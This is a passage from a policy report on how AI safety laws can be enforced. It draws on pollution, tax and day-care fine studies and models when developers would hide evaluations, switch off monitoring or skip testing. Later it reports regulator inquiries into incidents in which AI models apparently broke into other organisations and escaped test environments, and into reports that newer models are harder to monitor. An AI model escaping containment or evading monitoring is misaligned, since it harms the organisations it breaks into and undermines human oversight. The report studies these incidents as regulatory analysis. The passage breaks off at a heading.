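where μ measures how error-prone people are. At a μ near zero they almost always choose the best strategy, and at a very high μ they choose at random. A single value, 976, reproduced every violation rate to within 14 percentage points. The estimate fell from 1,144 in the early runs to 747 in the later ones, as students gained experience. A regulator that makes complying only just worthwhile, as Harrington's cheapest scheme does, should therefore expect firms in the strict group to comply only about half the time.

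The students' mistakes sometimes helped the regulator. In theory, a firm with a cost of 200 and only a 10% chance of leaving the strict group should always violate. By Cason and Gangadharan's counts, students in this position complied in 42% of all periods, compared with 30% when leaving was easy, because they spent much more time in the strict group. A regulator might therefore do better with a long spell of strict treatment than the model suggests.

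None of these runs put everyone in a single group and treated them equally. Clark and colleagues did compare Harrington's scheme with simple random inspections, and the scheme performed well on compliance per inspection.

### High priority violators

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies the label "high priority violator" to plants that seriously or repeatedly break air pollution rules. These plants face more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines, and they keep the label until they have resolved every violation.

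In 2011 a worker at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak made the refinery a high priority violator. The next year, its fine for a minor release was twice as large as its fine for an earlier release of the same kind. The refinery lost the high priority label in 2013, after it invested twice in pollution control and monitoring.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effects of this system using records of inspections, violations, fines and investments at more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013. The quarterly averages below come from a 2019 draft.

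| Status of plant | Chance of an inspection | Average fine | Chance of investing in pollution control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

The records don't show what compliance costs each plant, so the economists inferred it from behaviour. A violator can invest now and probably return to compliance, or wait and risk more inspections and fines. If it invests only when the expected penalties for waiting are large, investing must be expensive. They tried many combinations of costs and kept the mix that best reproduced when plants invested and how often they invested again. In the draft, the estimated cost of investing was equivalent to a fine of $218,000 to $450,000 for about 96% of plants.

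Blundell and colleagues then simulated how plants with these costs would behave under other rules. Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage the same would require 519% more in fines.

Steeper escalation added little in the draft's simulations, where doubling the fines for high-priority violators reduced damage by less than 3%. Blundell and colleagues also tried fining each violator for the extra damage it caused. That cut pollution by 13%, but average fines were about 180 times higher.

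Rising penalties save on fines because violations in this model happen by accident. Fining a plant for its first violation achieves nothing if the plant has had no chance to fix the problem, so it is cheaper to wait and fine only the plants that leave the problem unfixed. Most plants then invest in a fix before the heavy fines begin.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on how much costs differ between plants. When the economists assumed in the draft that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised damage by only about 21%. When costs differed, a uniform fine was too low to make the most reluctant plants comply, and about 30% of all plants became high priority violators, compared with 1.3% under the existing rules. These estimates are imprecise. The standard error for damage without escalation was about a quarter of the estimate.

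The simulations removed the higher fines and the other burdens of the label, such as bad publicity, but didn't change each status's inspection rate, so they can't show how much the extra inspections contribute. That matters for AI because more frequent or more thorough audits may be easier to impose on a developer than a fine large enough to deter it.

### When Florida raised its top penalties

A change in Florida's penalties allows a test based on plants' observed behavior. In 2012 the EPA reviewed the state's enforcement and judged its penalties for high-priority violations inadequate. Florida then raised those penalties substantially and changed little for other plants.

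Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*, found that emissions of harmful pollutants from all Florida plants fell by about 31%. Plants with the highest expected compliance costs improved most. Blundell found consistent results when comparing Florida with Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina, and with statistically similar plants.

Plants that weren't priority violators improved too. They may have wanted to avoid the harsher treatment, or they may have concluded from the federal review that Florida was getting tougher in general. Blundell notes that the results fit the theory of escalating enforcement but don't rule out other explanations.

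A 31% fall is hard to reconcile with the simulation in which doubling the top fines had little effect. One possible reason is that the simulation lets plants change only their large investments, although they can also cut emissions by maintaining their equipment better. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that they would understate the value of escalation if the threat of penalties led plants to do more maintenance. Florida's old penalties were also unusually weak by the EPA's standards, so there was more to gain from raising them. Florida may be the closer comparison for the American AI laws because their penalty caps are low.

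### How other companies react to a fine

A fine can also change the behaviour of companies that didn't receive it. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward studied fines for water pollution in the United States. One additional fine reduced the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant.

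This is good evidence for fines but not particularly for rising ones. If plants complied mainly because a record would bring them harsher treatment, the fined plant should have reacted much more than its neighbours, since only its record had changed. The similar reactions suggest that plants instead learned that the regulator was willing to fine. Shimshack and Ward conclude that a small additional investment in enforcement could greatly improve water quality.

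Frontier developers would certainly hear about a fine on a rival, but a regulator that is unlikely to detect violations will rarely impose one. If developers together commit ten breaches a year and the regulator sanctions 5% of them, it will impose one fine every two years on average. Developers would also notice what the fine was for, and they would learn little about their chances of getting away with hiding an evaluation from a penalty for a weakened filter that outsiders had spotted.

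### The enforcement pyramid in practice

Ayres and Braithwaite designed the enforcement pyramid to influence attitudes as well as behaviour. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, explains that if the regulator has tried persuasion first, companies should see later penalties as legitimate, and the penalties should not destroy their moral commitment to the law.

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked Australian firms how they and an enforcement agency had reacted to each other throughout an investigation. They found little evidence that the agency had followed a tit-for-tat strategy. Where it had, they found a small amount of evidence that firms behaved better, and none that their attitudes improved. A more conciliatory approach, based on restorative justice, had clearer effects on attitudes but not on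 behaviour.

These results suggest that writing escalating sanctions into law doesn't ensure that officials will use them. They don't refute the enforcement pyramid, since a strategy that officials seldom use is hard to test. The records also depend on firms' accounts of how the agency had treated them, and a firm under investigation may not recognize a concession.

One reason officials don't follow the strategy may be that it is hard to carry out. According to *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009), it requires them to be able to work out which style suits a company, apply that style, and control any unintended harm.

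Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), which summarizes a review of the research, adds that front-line officials need guidance or training to use their discretion well. Otherwise they may treat similar companies differently or show favouritism, and companies may no longer know what to expect. The same can happen when several agencies apply the approach differently. A frontier developer might answer to the European Commission and three state Attorneys General, and one of them might sue over a breach that another forgives.

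### What carries over to a handful of developers

The air pollution results are the strongest evidence for graduated enforcement, but they concern violations that the regulator knows about. In the model, a plant and its regulator learn of a violation at the same time, and the plant then decides whether to fix it but cannot conceal it.

The data have the same limitation. Blundell and colleagues assume plants' self-reports are accurate, reasoning that lying to the regulator carries a far heavier penalty than an emissions violation. They also count a plant as compliant when its inspection is overdue and nobody has reported a problem. A plant that hid its pollution would therefore appear compliant in the study.

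Inspections were also frequent. At the quarterly rates in the table, a compliant plant has about a 30% chance of at least one inspection in a year, and a high priority violator has about an 87% chance. Inspectors could measure what came out of a chimney and compare it with a limit, which is easier than checking compliance with a vaguely worded safety framework.

The evidence therefore supports rising penalties mainly as a way to get known problems fixed, such as a weakened safeguard that a tester has exposed. Under EU law, the Commission can increase the pressure until the developer restores the safeguard. The New York and Illinois laws don't clearly raise the penalty while a violation remains unfixed, and it was this kind of increase that made the high priority label expensive.

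It is less clear how much a regulator would save by escalating penalties against AI developers, because much of the simulated benefit came from differences in cost across thousands of plants. Developers probably also differ in how much they gain from a breach, but there are only a handful of them.

The laboratory results are also discouraging when detection is rare. The earlier example cut both inspection rates to a tenth, which made violating by far the cheapest strategy. Putting those costs into Cason and Gangadharan's model of imperfect choice, with μ at 976, gives a compliance rate of about 29% in the strict group, down from 71% at the original rates. With μ at 747, the value for experienced students, it is about 20%. All the remaining compliance comes from firms mistakenly choosing a more expensive strategy, and a company with good lawyers would make fewer such mistakes.

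An older tax experiment suggests a better design for hidden breaches. Alm and colleagues, whose work Cason and Gangadharan describe, compared checking people's future tax returns with checking their past ones after a random audit found cheating. When the auditor checked future returns, people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for the next two periods. Checking past returns produced more compliance because people couldn't go back and correct them. Pollution inspectors usually can't check past years because they can't measure old emissions, but an AI regulator could if developers had to keep their test logs.

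Suppose that discovering one hidden evaluation exposes all the earlier ones, and that the Commission can fine each at the $600 million maximum. With a detection probability of 2%, the first hidden evaluation adds $12 million to the developer's expected fines. The second adds almost $24 million, because it also makes the first more likely to be discovered. The fifth adds about $58 million, more than the $50 million the developer gains from it. At a detection probability of 5%, even the second is unprofitable.

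The expected penalty then rises with each breach, even before the regulator has detected any. This approach doesn't stop the first few breaches, and it depends on complete logs and a high cap. Under New York's caps, even the hundredth hidden evaluation would add less than $3 million.

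## Whether threats make firms less cooperative and less candid

Heavier penalties can backfire in two ways. They may make a company less willing to obey when nobody is watching, or they may leave that willingness unchanged but make it profitable to hide more, test less and promise less. Fair treatment by the regulator can restore a company's willingness to obey, but it won't stop the company from hiding a test result if hiding it is profitable.

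### Students in an invented country

The largest test of the slippery slope framework, in which compliance depends on trust in an authority and on its power, measured what people say they would do. Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations*, asked 14,509 students to imagine running a business in a made-up country called Varosia. Each student read one of four randomly assigned descriptions, in which citizens either trusted the tax authorities or didn't, and the authorities were either good or bad at catching and punishing evaders. The students then rated statements on a nine-point scale. The table gives the average change in points.

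| What students rated | More power, low trust | More power, high trust | More trust, low power | More trust, high power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intention to pay | +1.64 | +1.28 | +1.43 | +1.06 |
| Paying because it is right | −0.26 | +0.22 | +0.85 | +1.33 |
| Readiness to evade in specific situations | −0.27 | −0.42 | −0.56 | −0.71 |

Where trust was low, power slightly reduced willing compliance, but the general intention to pay rose by much more. Power increased willing compliance where trust was high. Looking at each country separately, Batrancea and colleagues found that power clearly reduced willing compliance under low trust in 13 countries and had no clear effect in the other 31.

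The situations in the last row are the closest to a hidden breach. One question asked whether the student would leave a cash payment off the tax return when the customer hadn't wanted an invoice. Power mattered much less in these situations, and trust had about twice as much effect. This supports the case for regulators building trust where detection is difficult, though even here power didn't increase evasion.

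It is less clear how trust and power combine. A meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment works better where trust is high, but three tests of the slippery slope framework found no such interaction. Batrancea and colleagues later found that trust and power each mattered somewhat less to the general intention to pay taxes when the other was high. They found the strongest effect in countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, where people already trust the authorities, and suggest that very strict enforcement may provoke resistance there.

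These results are the stated intentions of students, most of whom had little experience of paying tax. The experiment also described the powerful authority as having effective prosecution, a large budget and heavy penalties all at once. It therefore can't show how people react to heavy penalties from an authority that rarely catches anyone, which is the likely situation in frontier AI.

### Late parents

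The best-known evidence that a fine can worsen actual conduct comes from day care centres in Haifa. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how often parents collected their children late at ten centres over 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late, and they dropped it at the start of the seventeenth week.

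Late collections at the six centres averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine, about 16 while it applied, and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8 over the whole period.

Many readers take the study to show that the fine turned a moral duty into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also emphasize what the fine taught parents about the consequences of lateness. The original contract didn't mention lateness, so parents who were often late might have feared some serious but unspecified consequence. The fine suggested that they would face nothing worse than a small charge, and they still believed this after the centres withdrew the fine.

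A low penalty cap could have a similar effect on AI companies. A developer that breaks a voluntary safety promise risks a scandal of unknown size, whereas a $1 million cap might make the same conduct look like a minor business expense. But the day care study can't show how a fine affects hidden breaches, because the teacher who stayed behind saw every late parent.

Other studies suggest that the result depends on how the fine is designed. In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine parents who collected their children late from its 32 children's centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, found that late collections fell by about 40%, from 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents first and explained how lateness affected staff. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child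 as a last resort. The scheme is close to graduated enforcement, but the town introduced all these measures together, so nobody can tell which ones reduced lateness.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, presented the Haifa situation to online survey participants and found that a fine reduced their own expected lateness. The effect disappeared when the fine ended, and there was no sign that the fine had changed participants' moral judgment of lateness. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment. The Haifa result is evidence that a small fine can backfire, but it doesn't show that fines usually do.

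### Sanctions that people think are unfair

Australia's tax office sent revised tax bills to 42,000 people who had invested in mass-marketed tax schemes, and most resisted paying. Murphy interviewed 29 of the investors for *Procedural justice and tax compliance* and found that many had defied the tax office because they thought its procedures were unfair.

The American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness Works* (2015) describes a study that surveyed 359 tax offenders three times. Fair treatment was linked to compliance partly because it made the authority seem legitimate. Social identity, roughly a person's sense of belonging to the community, seemed to matter slightly more.

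These studies concern real disputes, but they rely on taxpayers' own reports. Someone who owes money has a reason to call the demand unfair, so the resentment may partly be an excuse for not paying. Companies have the same reason, and complaining about procedure may also help them weaken a regulator that threatens their profits.

People may accept an authority but reject the law it enforces. Murphy, Tyler and Curtis, in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, point out that earlier research focused on the authority and neglected the law. Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, uses the enforcement of Australia's laws against cartels to show why the distinction matters for companies.

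Fines alone often fail to persuade a business that its conduct was wrong, so a skilful regulator adds a moral message to the sanction. This can work only if the public and politicians also regard the offence as serious. Without their support, the business is likely to see the message as unfair or stigmatizing, which makes it less likely to comply in the long run. Large companies may also lobby politicians to weaken the regulator. Most regulators then avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly and therefore ineffectively. Parker calls this the compliance trap.

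AI regulators have one advantage over Australia's cartel regulator. Price-fixing had long been normal business in Australia, whereas several frontier developers have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. Those developers would struggle to argue that hiding evidence about biological weapons is harmless, but they could more easily dismiss a fine for a late filing or a disputed phrase in a safety framework. Political support is also uncertain, since New York cut its fines before they took effect and members of Congress have drafted bills to override the state laws.

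### What large companies report

Evidence from companies gives less reason to worry about threats. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about the country's competition and consumer regulator. Its former chairman, Allan Fels, had publicized enforcement so aggressively that business leaders accused him of conducting trials by media. If threats destroy goodwill, the companies that found the regulator most threatening should have felt less obliged to obey it.

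Instead, companies that considered enforcement likely and severe reported a stronger sense of duty and did more to ensure that they complied. Parker and Nielsen then sorted 898 of the companies into three groups by their overall opinion of the regulator.

| View of the regulator | Share of companies | Practical steps to comply | Attitudes to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening, and not very fair | 46% | More | Less positive |
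| Fair, but not threatening | 35% | Fewer | No better than the first group |
| Strong, fair and flexible | 19% | About as many as the first group | Most positive |

Fairness therefore improved attitudes only when companies also thought the regulator was strong. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid better than it fits a policy of cooperation without a credible threat.

One result does support the critics. Companies that had dealt with the regulator in the previous six years took more steps to comply, but were also more inclined to resist it and to treat the law as something to bend to their own purposes. Contact with a regulator may teach companies how to comply with it and how to resist it. The regulator may also have investigated companies that were already uncooperative.

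The survey can't show which explanation is right. One senior person answered for each company, and the answers cover attitudes and management procedures rather than breaches. A company that takes the law seriously may also pay more attention to enforcement, so its sense of duty could explain its fear of sanctions rather than the reverse.

### Companies that invest in being hard to inspect

A company can respond to a threat by hiding more even if its attitude to the law doesn't change. Heyes describes a model in which firms spend money on "uninspectability". A factory might build clean but useless sections so that an inspector taking samples is less likely to find the illegal outlet. In the United States, where inspectors may have to carry out the first stages of an inspection from outside the fence, a factory could buy more land to keep their sensors farther away.

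An AI developer could run alarming tests outside its usual logging system, restrict the results to two or three people, or discuss them only in person. These measures slow work down, so a developer will take them only if the expected penalty is large enough.

Let a be the chance of an inspection, F the fine, t the thoroughness of the inspection and n the amount spent on concealment. The chance that an inspection finds a breach is p(t, n), which rises with t and falls with n. A company that breaks the rule therefore expects to pay

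a × p(t, n) × F + n

Doubling either the fine or the frequency of inspections doubles what the company saves by making a breach harder to find. More thorough inspection reduces that saving if, as Heyes assumes, it makes each dollar spent on concealment less effective.

Suppose hiding an evaluation is worth $50 million to a developer, and secretly switching off a monitoring system is worth another $10 million. The developer can spend $30 million to make both breaches much harder to find. The fine applies to each breach separately.

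| Enforcement | Fine per breach | Chance of detection, open / concealed | Profit from hiding the evaluation openly in the records | Profit from both breaches with concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $50 million | 40% / 4% | $30 million | $26 million |
| Double the fine | $100 million | 40% / 4% | $10 million | $22 million |
| Double the inspections | $50 million | 80% / 8% | $10 million | $22 million |
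| Double the fine, inspect thoroughly | $100 million | 45% / 25% | $5 million | A loss of $20 million |

Under the original rules, the developer does best if it hides the evaluation but leaves the evidence in its records and keeps the monitoring system on. If legislators double the fine, it does better to pay for concealment. It then also switches off the monitoring, because with concealment in place a second breach adds little risk, so it commits two breaches instead of one. Doubling the number of inspections has the same result.

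If inspections are thorough, money spent on concealment is wasted, and a fine of just over $111 million deters both breaches. If inspections are superficial, the fine needed is just over $500 million. Illinois has set how often auditors must examine a developer, but nobody has yet written the standards that will determine how thorough the audits must be. Heyes's model suggests that thoroughness deserves more attention.

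The model is theoretical, and a regulator's records would be a poor test of it because a company that conceals its breaches looks compliant in them. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the pollution sources officially classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

Firms can also take time to develop ways to hide violations. Heyes notes that more frequent inspections may therefore seem to work well at first and then lose some of their effect as firms adapt. A factory may need years to replace its equipment, but an AI developer could change where it stores test results within days.

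### The choice not to test

A company can avoid being caught hiding bad results by not doing the research that might produce them. Polinsky and Shavell examined this problem in later work on product risks. In their model, a firm can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. Voluntary disclosure encourages this research because the firm can advertise good news and keep quiet about bad news. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm may decide not to look, because bad news would reduce its sales.

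Customers are better off if a firm has to disclose what it knows about its product's risks. But a duty to disclose can lead the firm to gather less information in the first place. In the model, this problem disappears if the firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, whatever it knew, because it then gains nothing by staying silent. Such liability wouldn't fully solve the problem for a catastrophe that cost more than the developer was worth.

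The developer with the hidden evaluation faces a similar choice before it runs the test. Suppose the test costs $1 million and helps engineers improve the model, which is worth $5 million. There is a 20% chance of an alarming result. Disclosing that result would delay the release and cost $50 million, so a policy of testing and disclosing has an expected value of

5 − 1 − 0.2 × 50 = −$6 million

If the developer tests and hides any bad result, it keeps the test's $4 million net benefit but risks a penalty in the 20% of cases where the result is bad. The next table compares the developer's choices under different expected penalties (the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it).

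| Expected penalty | Test and disclose | Test and hide | Do not test | Best choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$6 million | +$4 million | $0 | Test and hide |
| $60 million for hiding | −$6 million | −$8 million | $0 | Do not test |
| $10 million for not testing | −$6 million | +$4 million | −$10 million | Test and hide |
| Both penalties | −$6 million | −$8 million | −$10 million | Test and disclose |

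A penalty for hiding test results doesn't by itself produce disclosure. Once the expected penalty passes $20 million, the developer stops testing, and raising the penalty further doesn't change that. This may be worse for safety than hiding a result, because engineers who know about a danger might fix or report it. A penalty for not testing also fails by itself, because the developer runs the test and hides the result.

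In this example, the expected penalty must exceed $50 million for hiding and $6 million for not testing. If the authority sanctions half of all missing tests, the fine for not testing has to be more than $12 million. The EU could impose a fine that large on a large developer, but none of the American states could for a single violation.

A missing test should be easier to detect than a hidden result if the rules specify the test, because the authority can ask for it. A developer could still run a weak version with easy questions, so the rules also have to define how rigorous the test must be.

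Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, and the Commission can demand the results. California relies much more on the developer's own framework. Its transparency reports cover only assessments done under that framework, which makes it less risky for developers to run extra tests but also leaves them room to hide the results. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith may also discourage testing, because a manager who never ordered a test can more easily claim to have believed that the model was safe.

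### Why promise anything specific?

When a law punishes a company for breaking its own framework, the company can lower its risk of punishment by promising less. There is still a serious argument for punishing only broken promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Safe work is slower and more expensive, while unsafe work risks a disaster that wipes out the team's winnings.

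If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, both teams would be better off working safely, but each tends to cut corners. When the chance is lower, the teams do better overall by taking the risk, so punishing every risky choice would sacrifice useful innovation. A regulator may not know which range the chance of disaster falls in.

Han and colleagues therefore let each team choose whether to make a safety pledge, and punish only teams that break one. A pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. A team that refuses can cut corners without punishment, but then a rival that would have worked safely under a joint pledge cuts corners too. In the model, this produces more safety in the conflict range than punishment alone, without suppressing risks that the teams benefit from taking.

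The result depends on a pledge having one clear meaning and on someone noticing when a team breaks it. The payoffs also leave out harm to people outside the race, who would be the main victims of a biological attack. California lets developers decide how demanding their frameworks are, so a developer can meet the duty to have a framework by writing a vague one and still keep much of the freedom it would have had by refusing to pledge.

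The earlier estimates for the weakened safeguard show how much a vague promise could reduce a developer's risk of sanction. If a developer promises only "appropriate" filtering, the chance of proving a breach is perhaps 0.25. If it promises that the filter will block 95% of requests in a named test, the chance might be 0.8. With a 0.4 chance that someone notices the breach and a 0.5 chance of a sanction after proof, the overall chance of a sanction is 5% for the vague promise and 16% for the specific one.

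With a $600 million fine, the expected penalty for a breach would be $30 million under the vague promise and $96 million under the specific one. Even an honest company has reason to prefer the vague wording. If it has a 10% chance of breaking the promise by accident, the specific wording raises its expected fine by $6.6 million. Under California's $1 million cap, the difference is only $11,000, so larger fines make vague promises much more attractive unless the law also controls what developers must promise.

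### What the revised frameworks suggest

Several changes in 2025 and 2026 fit this prediction. As Gallagher reported, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy California's law shortly before the law took effect. A company worried about liability would likely keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. But Anthropic might also have wanted a simple document that followed the statute's list of topics.

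xAI's experience shows the risk of being specific, since outsiders needed only to compare its model's honesty score with the limit in its framework. OpenAI's wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was much harder to pin down. OpenAI could keep its promise to clarify the text by stating that the extra safeguards apply only to models with long-range autonomy. The requirement would then be clearer and, on the Midas Project's reading, weaker.

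Firms can weaken their promises for reasons other than fear of penalties, such as competition. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote this months before California passed SB 53. The commitment to pause development that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was voluntary.

California's fines are also too small to worry these companies much, although a lawsuit could bring bad publicity and expose internal documents. The law covers all the leading developers, so there are no similar developers outside it to compare them with. The revisions show that developers weaken or narrow their promises, but not how much of this the law caused.

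### How the rules could reward candour

Legislators could set minimum content for every developer's framework, including the tests to run, the results that require action and the safeguards that must follow. The minimum would be hard to keep up to date, and some developers would do no more than it requires. If they also had a general duty to investigate serious risks, they would have less excuse for ignoring a new danger.

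Vague wording needs a different remedy. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and legislators could apply the same principle to safety frameworks. Under that rule, OpenAI would have lost the argument over any sentence that supported both readings. The rule would encourage developers to make clear promises, but those promises could still be very weak, so it would work only if the law also set minimum content for the frameworks. Courts may also be reluctant to punish a company under a reading it could reasonably have rejected.

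Mandatory tests directly address a developer's choice not to look for problems. They would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of looking, because rivals would have to run the same tests. The tests need to be demanding enough that passing them is informative, and an outsider should choose at least some of the questions.

Regulators can also make disclosure cheaper. Reduced fines for self-reporting help after a breach, but the developer's main cost in the example is the $50 million delay. If a faster review and help with safeguards cut that cost to $15 million, testing and disclosing would be worth an expected $1 million, so the developer would choose to test even without a penalty for refusing. An expected penalty of just over $15 million would then deter it from hiding a bad result. With the EU's maximum penalty of $600 million, that requires a detection probability of just over 2.5%.

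In the dumping model that Heyes describes, a higher fine can backfire, but making legal disposal cheaper reliably reduces illegal dumping. This supports making disclosure less burdensome for AI firms. The lighter burden has to come from quicker or better review, because a regulator that just approved dangerous models faster would increase disclosure but reduce safety.

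## Whether the strongest sanctions can be used against so few firms

The enforcement pyramid depends on companies expecting the regulator to use its strongest sanctions as a last resort. A regulator may have good reasons to hesitate to use them when there are only five or six frontier developers and governments are among their customers.

### The deterrence trap

The law professor John Coffee described one such reason, which he called the deterrence trap, in his 1981 paper *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*. A fine cannot take more than a company owns, so if a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, fines cannot deter it once the probability of detection drops below 10%.

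Even a fine well below that limit hurts people who had no part in the crime. Shareholders lose money, workers lose jobs and customers may pay more. Judges and prosecutors know this, so they may go easy on the company. A company that expects leniency has little reason to fear the maximum penalty.

For frontier developers, the limit on wealth matters mainly when the gains are very large. In the earlier example, deterring the hidden evaluation took a fine of $2.5 billion, which a developer worth $200 billion could survive. But suppose its managers believe that an early release would beat their rivals and be worth $10 billion. With a 2% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $500 billion, two and a half times what the company is worth.

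Coffee proposed an "equity fine", in which the company hands over newly issued shares instead of cash. A developer worth $200 billion could pay about $2.5 billion by giving the state a 1.25% stake. The loss would fall on existing shareholders, and the company would keep its cash for salaries and safety work. However, the state would then profit whenever the developer did well, which is awkward for a regulator. None of the four AI laws provides for such a fine.

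### When governments need the companies they regulate

Prosecutors have already had to decide whether to risk destroying one of the few large firms in an industry. When the US Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen in 2002, the firm had about 28,000 American employees, most of whom had never worked on Enron's accounts. Andersen collapsed, leaving four large accounting firms. Three years later one of them, KPMG, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors could have indicted KPMG, but they settled for $456 million and an outside monitor, at least partly because another collapse would have left only three large firms.

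Governments also rely on frontier developers for security. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. In June 2026 Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Agence Europe reports that Anthropic has also offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that houses the AI Office. The Commission might weaken Europe's defences by ordering such a model off the market.

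### How far the Commission has gone

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. The office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers.

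Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Some providers got no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

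In a separate round of requests, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

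On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. After four months, the Commission was therefore still on the first step and had not publicly found either company in breach.

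Four months is not long for a regulator, and the Commission has moved in the order that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. But it has few people for the work. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter, several campaign groups and researchers urged European leaders to follow up the requests with the full range of measures, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about evaluation results and computing power, which would help more with hidden breaches.

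### Does the AI Act cover testing?

The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for these incidents, because both happened during tests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing, which would mean that a model that escapes from a test hasn't entered service.

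An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can intervene if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Scannell's reading stays closer to the definition, while the Commission's fits better with the law's purpose of preventing large-scale harm. Even under its own reading, the Commission may have no case if a model escapes but nobody in Europe is harmed, although a safety regulator needs the warning that such a near miss provides.

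The hidden evaluation is an easier case for the Commission. Although the developer ran the test before release, it then put the model on the market, so the duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks apply. A developer that used the model only internally would have a stronger defence. Until a court decides, the dispute over the exemption weakens deterrence. If a developer thinks it has an even chance of winning that dispute, the expected penalty from a $600 million fine for an escape during testing falls by half.

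### What American authorities have done

California's SB 53 has been in force for most of a year, but no lawsuit under it appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Attorney General may be investigating privately, since the office would neither confirm nor deny an inquiry into GPT-5.3-Codex. New York and Illinois can't yet enforce their laws.

Others have sued under older laws. In June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged deceptive practices, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, a suit that OpenAI calls completely without merit. Neither case depends on a developer's safety framework.

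The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A company that keeps a test result secret can still mislead its customers about safety, so consumer protection law might apply to a hidden evaluation even where a state's AI law does not.

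### Two models withdrawn in June

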